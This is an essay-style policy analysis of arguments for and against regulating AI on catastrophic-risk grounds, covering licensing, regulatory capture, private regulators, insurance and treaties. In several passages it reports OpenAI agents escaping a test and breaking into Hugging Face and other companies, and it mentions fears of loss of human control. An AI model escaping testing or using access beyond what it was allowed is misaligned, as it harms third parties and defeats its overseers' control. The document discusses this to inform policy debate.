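Most of the new authority lets governments make companies disclose information. The exceptions are the European rules, which also require developers to reduce the risks they find, and the Commerce letter, which took two models off the market. None of the three federal measures that would have required frontier developers to report or seek permission is still in force. Biden's order lasted less than 15 months, the diffusion rule ended before companies had to comply with it, and the letter lasted 18 days.

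This record is some evidence against the idea that a frightening enough warning reliably brings lasting control, but the record is short. The oldest American state law in the table has been in force for 11 months, and the NIH's recombinant DNA guidelines were still strict at that age. The AI laws could change too, and they may well become stricter if an AI system causes a visible disaster.

### After the elections

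Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027. AI was rarely a leading campaign issue. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks the result could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but will not end the differences between states.

Trump can veto any bill until January 2029. If every member votes, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, which would require many Republicans. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees the veto as a chance for a light law that deals with the main concerns without holding back the industry. The measures most likely to become law are those the companies have already accepted. The accord Trump signed in September allows for making them law, and the FRONTIER Act also includes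 the accord's outside audits.

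## The case against regulating AI on catastrophic-risk grounds, and the replies

No American statute expressly lets the government keep an AI model off the market because it might cause a catastrophe. The head of a leading AI developer now wants Congress to pass such a law. Opponents of AI regulation find this suspicious, because companies rarely ask for rules that would hurt them.

### What companies and campaigners want

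In June 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that developers be required to submit their most powerful models to outside testers. The testers would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and AI that automates AI research and so speeds up the other three. If a model looked too dangerous, the government could block or reverse its release, much as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground an unsafe aircraft. Amodei wanted the law to confine this power to the four dangers and guard against political favouritism. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* described his ideas as going far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington.

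Amodei asked for more in the autumn. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he cited the July breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. Few catastrophe warnings come with a date, but by September 2027 people should be able to see whether AI has come close to this. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he set out five principles for a law. Michael Parekh (2026), who writes a newsletter about the AI industry, explains that the law would include a power to block training inside a company as well as releases. A developer would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, which could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to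 put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. The Next Web reported that they suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next piece of a text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied that developers could easily game the measure and that it misses much of what makes a model capable.

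Some campaigners want to stop AI development altogether. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone, drafted a treaty that would ban training with more than 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of California's threshold for safety plans. The treaty would also require owners to accept monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a quantity that costs roughly half a million dollars. Biden's reporting rule applied only to clusters at least about 6,000 times as powerful.

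### Rules that rivals cannot afford

Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's story of bootleggers and Baptists to AI in June 2023. In his version, the Baptists sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are executives who would make more money if government approval protected them from start-ups and free software. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a rush of state laws that he said hurt start-ups. In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), the law professor Gregory Dickinson expects similar regulatory capture with any law aimed at a new technology, for the reasons Olson and Stigler gave.

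A law could easily give established companies an advantage over start-ups. Suppose a regulator took six months to test each model. A company with a popular product could keep selling last year's model while it waited, but a start-up with nothing else to sell might run out of money.

If the big AI companies wanted strict rules, though, they should be paying to get them, and most of the money has gone toward opposing them. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state laws on AI, raised about $125 million in 2025, much of it from Andreessen's firm and from Brockman and his wife. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. Meta spent more than $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025 on all issues, including AI, while OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each.

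These figures make it hard to argue that the industry as a whole is buying regulation, but one company still could be. Anthropic has promised "substantial financial backing" for its own proposals. Neither side can easily explain Brockman, who helped fund the opponents of strict laws and then proposed limits on AI himself. He may have changed his mind, or he may prefer an agreement among companies to a law.

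American legislators have also tried to spare small companies. California's full rules apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly asked for lighter treatment of companies that are not at the frontier. If complying cost $20 million a year, a start-up would spend nothing, but a company just over the threshold would spend 4% of its revenue. The threshold therefore gives a mid-sized company a reason to stay below it or to sell itself to a larger company.

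A computing-power threshold set at today's frontier will also eventually cover smaller firms, as Dean Ball, a policy researcher who later helped to write the Trump administration's AI plan, points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Better training methods will let some dangerous models fall below the threshold. Ball would therefore regulate the largest developers as companies, whatever the size of a particular model.

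Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have more reason to worry. They usually cannot monitor how people use their models, and they cannot recall a model after release. A law that required either would in effect ban powerful open-weight models and leave the market to companies that sell access to closed ones, such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Amodei's June plan would let the government reverse a release, so it is fair to ask him whether it would have this effect. Such a requirement may also be the most likely route to regulatory capture, since legislators could adopt it without noticing that it favors those companies.

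A company can benefit from a warning it sincerely believes. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) agrees that competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked everyone to slow down. According to Parekh, Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% on the morning Amodei announced the 14-day wait. This suggests that investors did not expect the delay to cost the company much, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

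Whether a slowdown helps the leader depends on how it works. Anthropic's wait applies only after it trains a model that advances the frontier. If a law copied that design, a rival that was catching up would not have to wait, and the leader's advantage would shrink. If every company had to delay each new model by the same amount of time, the leader would stay ahead. A rule that made newcomers get a licence before starting would help the leader most.

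### Would a government regulator do better?

Ball worries more about capture by the industries that AI threatens than by technology companies, which he thinks have seldom lobbied for rules to keep out competitors. Lawyers, teachers, media companies and the healthcare industry would all have reasons to lobby a central AI regulator, which would give them a single place to slow AI down. Lawyers, for instance, might ask it to require that a licensed lawyer review every contract an AI writes, which would protect their fees without making a catastrophe less likely.

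He also doubts that an agency could keep up. Government departments are slow to adopt new technology, and Congress can underfund even a popular one. The Commerce Department bureau that enforces limits on chip exports often has support from both parties, but Ball describes it as underfunded and dependent on outdated computer systems. Developers may also hesitate to share safety information with an agency that could use it against them.

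Jiawei Zhang's *Nirvana AI Governance* (2025) puts the burden of proof on those who want regulation. In 1969 the economist Harold Demsetz criticised what he called the nirvana approach, which compares a real market with an ideal one and concludes from any gap that the market is inefficient. Zhang finds the same approach in proposals for AI licences and audits. Their supporters show that companies handle AI badly and assume that a government would handle it better, though a government may know less than the companies and react more slowly.

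Zhang is right about this, but the demand also applies to opponents of regulation, who have to show that companies would do better on their own, as well as that agencies fail. Zhang thinks self-regulation works especially well when users can see the improvement. A chatbot that invents court cases loses customers, so its maker has a reason to fix it. But customers can't see whether a developer has protected its model from theft, and most victims of a catastrophe would not be customers.

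Self-regulation of catastrophic risk has a poor record. In March 2023 Elon Musk and others called for a pause in training the most powerful models. Nobody paused, and Musk founded his own AI company that year. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped an earlier promise not to train more powerful models without adequate safeguards, arguing that it made little sense to stop alone while competitors continued. OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems during one of OpenAI's own tests. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in November against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves.

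Government regulators fail too, including the FAA, which Amodei takes as his model. It let Boeing's employees do much of the certification work for the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Yet flying is far safer than it was fifty years ago, so a regulator can be too close to its industry and still do much more good than harm.

### Private regulators and insurers

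Ball's own plan is to make private regulators compete. A government commission would license several of them, and a developer could choose one or none. A developer that met its regulator's safety standards and passed a yearly audit could not be sued for damage that somebody else did by misusing its model, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The commission could investigate a private regulator and take away its licence, but Ball would not let it write broad rules, because he wants to stop it from expanding its mission.

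Developers might choose the most lenient regulator. Ball replies that when a regulator loses its licence, all its clients lose their protection, including those that did nothing wrong, so every client has a reason to avoid a lax one. But if three of the five largest developers used the same regulator, revoking its licence would expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once, which would give the commission a reason to hesitate. American prosecutors faced a similar problem with accounting firms. A criminal case destroyed Arthur Andersen in 2002 and left only four large firms, and in 2005 prosecutors settled with one of the four, KPMG, instead of taking it to trial.

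A public-choice critic should also notice that the plan would give developers protection worth a great deal of money, while the future victims who would lose the right to sue don't yet know who they are. By Olson's reasoning, only the developers would lobby over it.

Insurers could do part of a regulator's job, since they lose money when their clients cause accidents. Developers may need pressure from insurers because a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion a year, but the company's own expected loss is only $500 million. It would therefore refuse to spend $2 billion a year to remove the danger, although doing so would prevent five times that much expected damage.

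In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Cristian Trout argues that insurers could correct some of this. They can inspect clients, charge more for risky behaviour, pay for safety research, and refuse cover. But insurance also makes clients less careful, because somebody else will pay, and some insurers have underpriced risks to win business or encouraged superficial compliance. Trout concludes that the market will probably not produce the right kind of cover unless the government intervenes. One option would be to make the few largest developers insure against catastrophes through a specialised insurer, ideally one that its policyholders own. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so the proposal should be treated with some caution.

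Insurance is most useful against smaller disasters. No insurer could pay out $1 trillion. American nuclear power companies share a pool of about $16 billion, and the law caps their liability at roughly that amount. If humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to make a claim. However, some precautions against smaller disasters would also help against larger ones.

These market-based plans would give officials much less authority than a licensing agency would have, but they still need government to pass new laws. Ball's plan needs a law that creates the commission and limits the right to sue, and Trout's needs one that makes developers buy insurance.

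### The fear of a world state

Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded the data company Palantir, has made a dramatic version of the argument against AI regulation. In interviews and lectures in 2025, he argued that the Antichrist, whom he imagines as a world tyrant, would win power by talking constantly about Armageddon and existential risk. In Thiel's account, people who feared nuclear war, climate change or AI would accept a world government that promised peace and safety, and that government would then stop technological progress. Apart from the theology, this is close to Caplan's worry that doomsday fears could lead to world government.

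Ball gives a more concrete example of a narrow control that grew. Officials called the first limits on chip sales to China a "small yard, high fence" approach, but buyers found ways around them. Ball thinks the Biden administration issued its worldwide "AI diffusion" rule because it found that it could not enforce the narrow policy without a broad one. But the next administration reversed this expansion by dropping the rule.

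A treaty to halt AI development would face the same pressure, because better methods let developers build a given model with less computing power. If the computing power needed for a dangerous model halved every year, a limit of 16 chips would have to fall to one after four years. Inspectors would then have to watch ordinary university laboratories. Monitoring could also create new dangers. Ball compares government-mandated monitoring devices on chips to the wiretap access that American law required in phone networks and that Chinese hackers appear to have exploited.

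Anthropic's requests have grown as well. In 2025 it supported disclosure laws. By June 2026 it wanted the government to be able to block releases, and by November Amodei wanted the government to have power over training too. He has said that still stronger measures may one day be necessary, so a critic could reasonably expect the list to get longer. Amodei argues that the evidence changed, first with Mythos and then with the Hugging Face breach, and that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew enough to write good rules. That is a good defence of each request, but the danger from AI, unlike a war, has no obvious end, so a power over training would probably last until legislators repealed it.

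The main reply to Thiel is that AI may concentrate power even if governments never regulate it. Amodei warns that a government with an army of automated drones would not need soldiers, who might refuse an illegal order. He also warns that AI could work out the private lives of every citizen from data already on sale. He would ban fully autonomous weapons inside the United States, stop agencies from buying bulk data they could not otherwise collect, and give anyone facing government action access to AI as capable as the government's. He fears companies too, citing the East India Company, which came to behave like a state. When Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* suggested to Thiel that Palantir's products might be useful to the tyrant he feared, Thiel said he didn't think that was what he was doing.

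Without a new law, officials can still use the old ones. In June the Commerce Department used a secret letter and an export-control statute to force Anthropic to switch off two models. A law that covered only four dangers, made officials publish their reasons and let companies appeal might give the government less freedom to act than it already claims. But that would be true only if Congress narrowed the old power at the same time, since otherwise officials would have both.

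### The opposite charge

Critics on the left accuse AI companies of using talk of extinction to escape regulation. Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with tobacco companies, which delayed regulation by asking for more research. He argues that AI companies instead emphasize possible disasters to draw politicians' attention away from discrimination and deepfakes, which are already happening.

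Kayser-Bril, who works for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, cites the timing as support. European Commission documents from 2021 did not list the collapse of society among the risks of AI. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction statement in a speech and seconds later praised the voluntary rules that companies had designed in the United States. She later pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

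Natasha Lennard notes in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026) that the September warnings came just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. Atal Ahmadzai argues in *Is the AI Threat a Corporate Strategy?* (2026) that talk of AI "going rogue" lets a company blame a machine for its own decisions. In *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge suggest a less conspiratorial mechanism: companies develop safety tests and training techniques, regulators come to rely on them, and attention moves from binding law to standards that the industry controls.

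The evidence for these accounts is mixed. The Commission's proposed delay to the AI Act fits Kayser-Bril's account, since it would mainly affect the rules on present harms. Yet American legislators passed laws on deepfakes and companion chatbots while the warnings were in the news, and Hoes and Gilardi found that reading about extinction did not make people less worried about present harms. Ahmadzai's point about blame is weaker in law than in public relations. Ball would protect developers from lawsuits over misuse by customers. But even he wrote, 15 months before OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked other companies, that few people would dispute that a company should be liable if its own model escaped from a test and defrauded strangers.

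Kayser-Bril also observes that the nuclear industry, which really can cause catastrophes, always played them down. He takes this as a sign of how new the AI companies' strategy is. A simpler explanation is that some of the executives believe what they say. Hinton and Bengio, who gave the same warning, have no AI company to protect from regulation.

### Telling the two accounts apart

Companies' warnings should lead to binding rules that keep competitors out if the companies are seeking regulatory capture, and to weak rules or none if they are seeking to avoid regulation.

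| Evidence | If companies want capture | If companies want to avoid rules | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position on binding bills | They support them | They oppose them | Most large developers opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic backed SB 53 and now wants more |
| Who warns of extinction | Those best able to afford rules | Those keenest to avoid rules | Andreessen opposes both the rules and the warnings |
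| Rules on present harms | Little effect | Delay or dilution | Proposed delay in Europe, new laws in the United States |
| Resulting laws | Costly licences with few exemptions | Voluntary promises | Disclosure laws that spare small firms, and a voluntary accord |
| New competitors | Fewer of them | Little change | Too early to tell |

The avoidance account is weakest at explaining who issues the warnings. Andreessen's firm has spent heavily to prevent strict AI laws, yet he ridicules the idea that AI will kill everyone. If talk of extinction were the industry's best defence against regulation, he should be using it. The resulting laws are hardest for the capture account to explain, because they cost little to obey and exempt small firms. A voluntary accord fits the avoidance account, but the president who arranged it had just called the fear of AI a hoax, so it is odd to credit the warnings.

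Different companies may also want different things. What they ask legislators for in private would be better evidence than anything they publish. A company that wanted to keep out rivals would ask for licences and low thresholds, while one that wanted to avoid rules would ask Congress to block state laws and keep the federal duties vague. On this last point Amodei's public position is against his company's interest in a light touch, since he wants states to be able to go further than federal law. (He may expect Anthropic to cope with strict states better than its rivals would.)

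The accord may soon provide a test of the two accounts. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House is considering giving it legal force. The companies that signed it would then have to decide whether to support penalties for breaking their own promises. A law that required a lot of paperwork but little safety would not help decide between the accounts, because both predict it.

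### Existing law and resilience

Some writers accept that AI can do serious harm but see no need for a new regulator. Michael Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, argues that existing laws, with some changes, are adequate. He thinks it is a mistake to regulate AI as a single technology, since it has different uses in medicine, commerce and war. He notes that Trump and Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under Biden and fought the big technology companies, have both stressed that existing law already applies to AI. Lind also has little faith in self-regulation, since most of the successes its supporters cite come from industries such as video games, where failure does the public little harm.

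Lind's approach works best when the harm is familiar and somebody can be sued or prosecuted afterwards. For example, a bank that discriminates breaks the same law whether or not it uses AI to do so. The approach works less well for a model that nobody has yet put to a particular use, such as one that escapes during testing.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) take a different middle position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the transformation will be only as fast as people and organisations change, which will be slow. They want governments to reform their institutions, and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI. A resilient country would, for example, repair software faster, keep its hospitals running through a cyberattack and detect new diseases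 early.

Such measures cost money but give officials almost no authority. They would also help against foreign hackers or an ordinary virus, so a government could justify many of them without deciding who is right about AI. But resilience is weakest where attackers have the advantage. Amodei thinks biological weapons may be such a case, since a new disease can spread faster than anyone can make a vaccine.

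### How much authority each approach gives government

| Approach | What officials could do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Demand safety plans and incident reports, and fine companies that hide them | A company can publish a bad plan and carry on |
| Liability | Nothing in advance, though courts can award damages | Damages cannot exceed what the company owns |
| Private regulators | License them, investigate them and close them | Developers may choose a lenient one, or none |
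| Compulsory insurance | Make developers buy cover | No insurer can cover the largest losses |
| Licensing | Block releases, and perhaps training | Officials can favour or punish particular companies |
| A treaty to halt development | Inspect computers and ban training in every member country | It needs wide surveillance, which may have to grow |

Disclosure gives officials little authority by itself, but it can lead to rules that give them more. Anthropic initially supported it partly for that reason, because it expected legislators to use the information to decide where to aim stronger rules. The information could equally show that a feared danger had not appeared.

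The sceptics disagree about liability. Dickinson favours general law, including the right to sue, because judges can apply old principles to new cases without guessing what technology will do next. Ball thinks liability would be a bad way to govern AI development. Courts often ask whether a company could have foreseen the harm, and since almost every human action involves intelligence, a company that sells intelligence could in theory foresee almost anything. He compares AI with the telephone, since people defrauded over the phone can't sue the phone company. He also objects that jurors with no knowledge of AI would end up writing the first safety standards, and that only about half of the money American courts award in such cases reaches the victims.

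The effect of licensing depends heavily on when officials can step in. A power to block releases protects people from customers who would misuse a model, but it would not have stopped the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, which were still in testing. To prevent that kind of accident, a regulator would need some authority over what happens inside the company. That authority would expose commercial secrets to the regulator and give it the most power to damage a company it disliked. Amodei's outside evaluators might reduce the need for this authority, because they could report a danger without being able to stop the work.

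An American licence would not bind a developer in China. A treaty could bind both countries, but only if each let foreigners inspect its data centres, and Ball sees no path to such an agreement at present. Governments could make a treaty less frightening by letting any member withdraw after giving notice, as nuclear arms treaties usually do, but any halt it imposed would then last only as long as every major power wanted it to.
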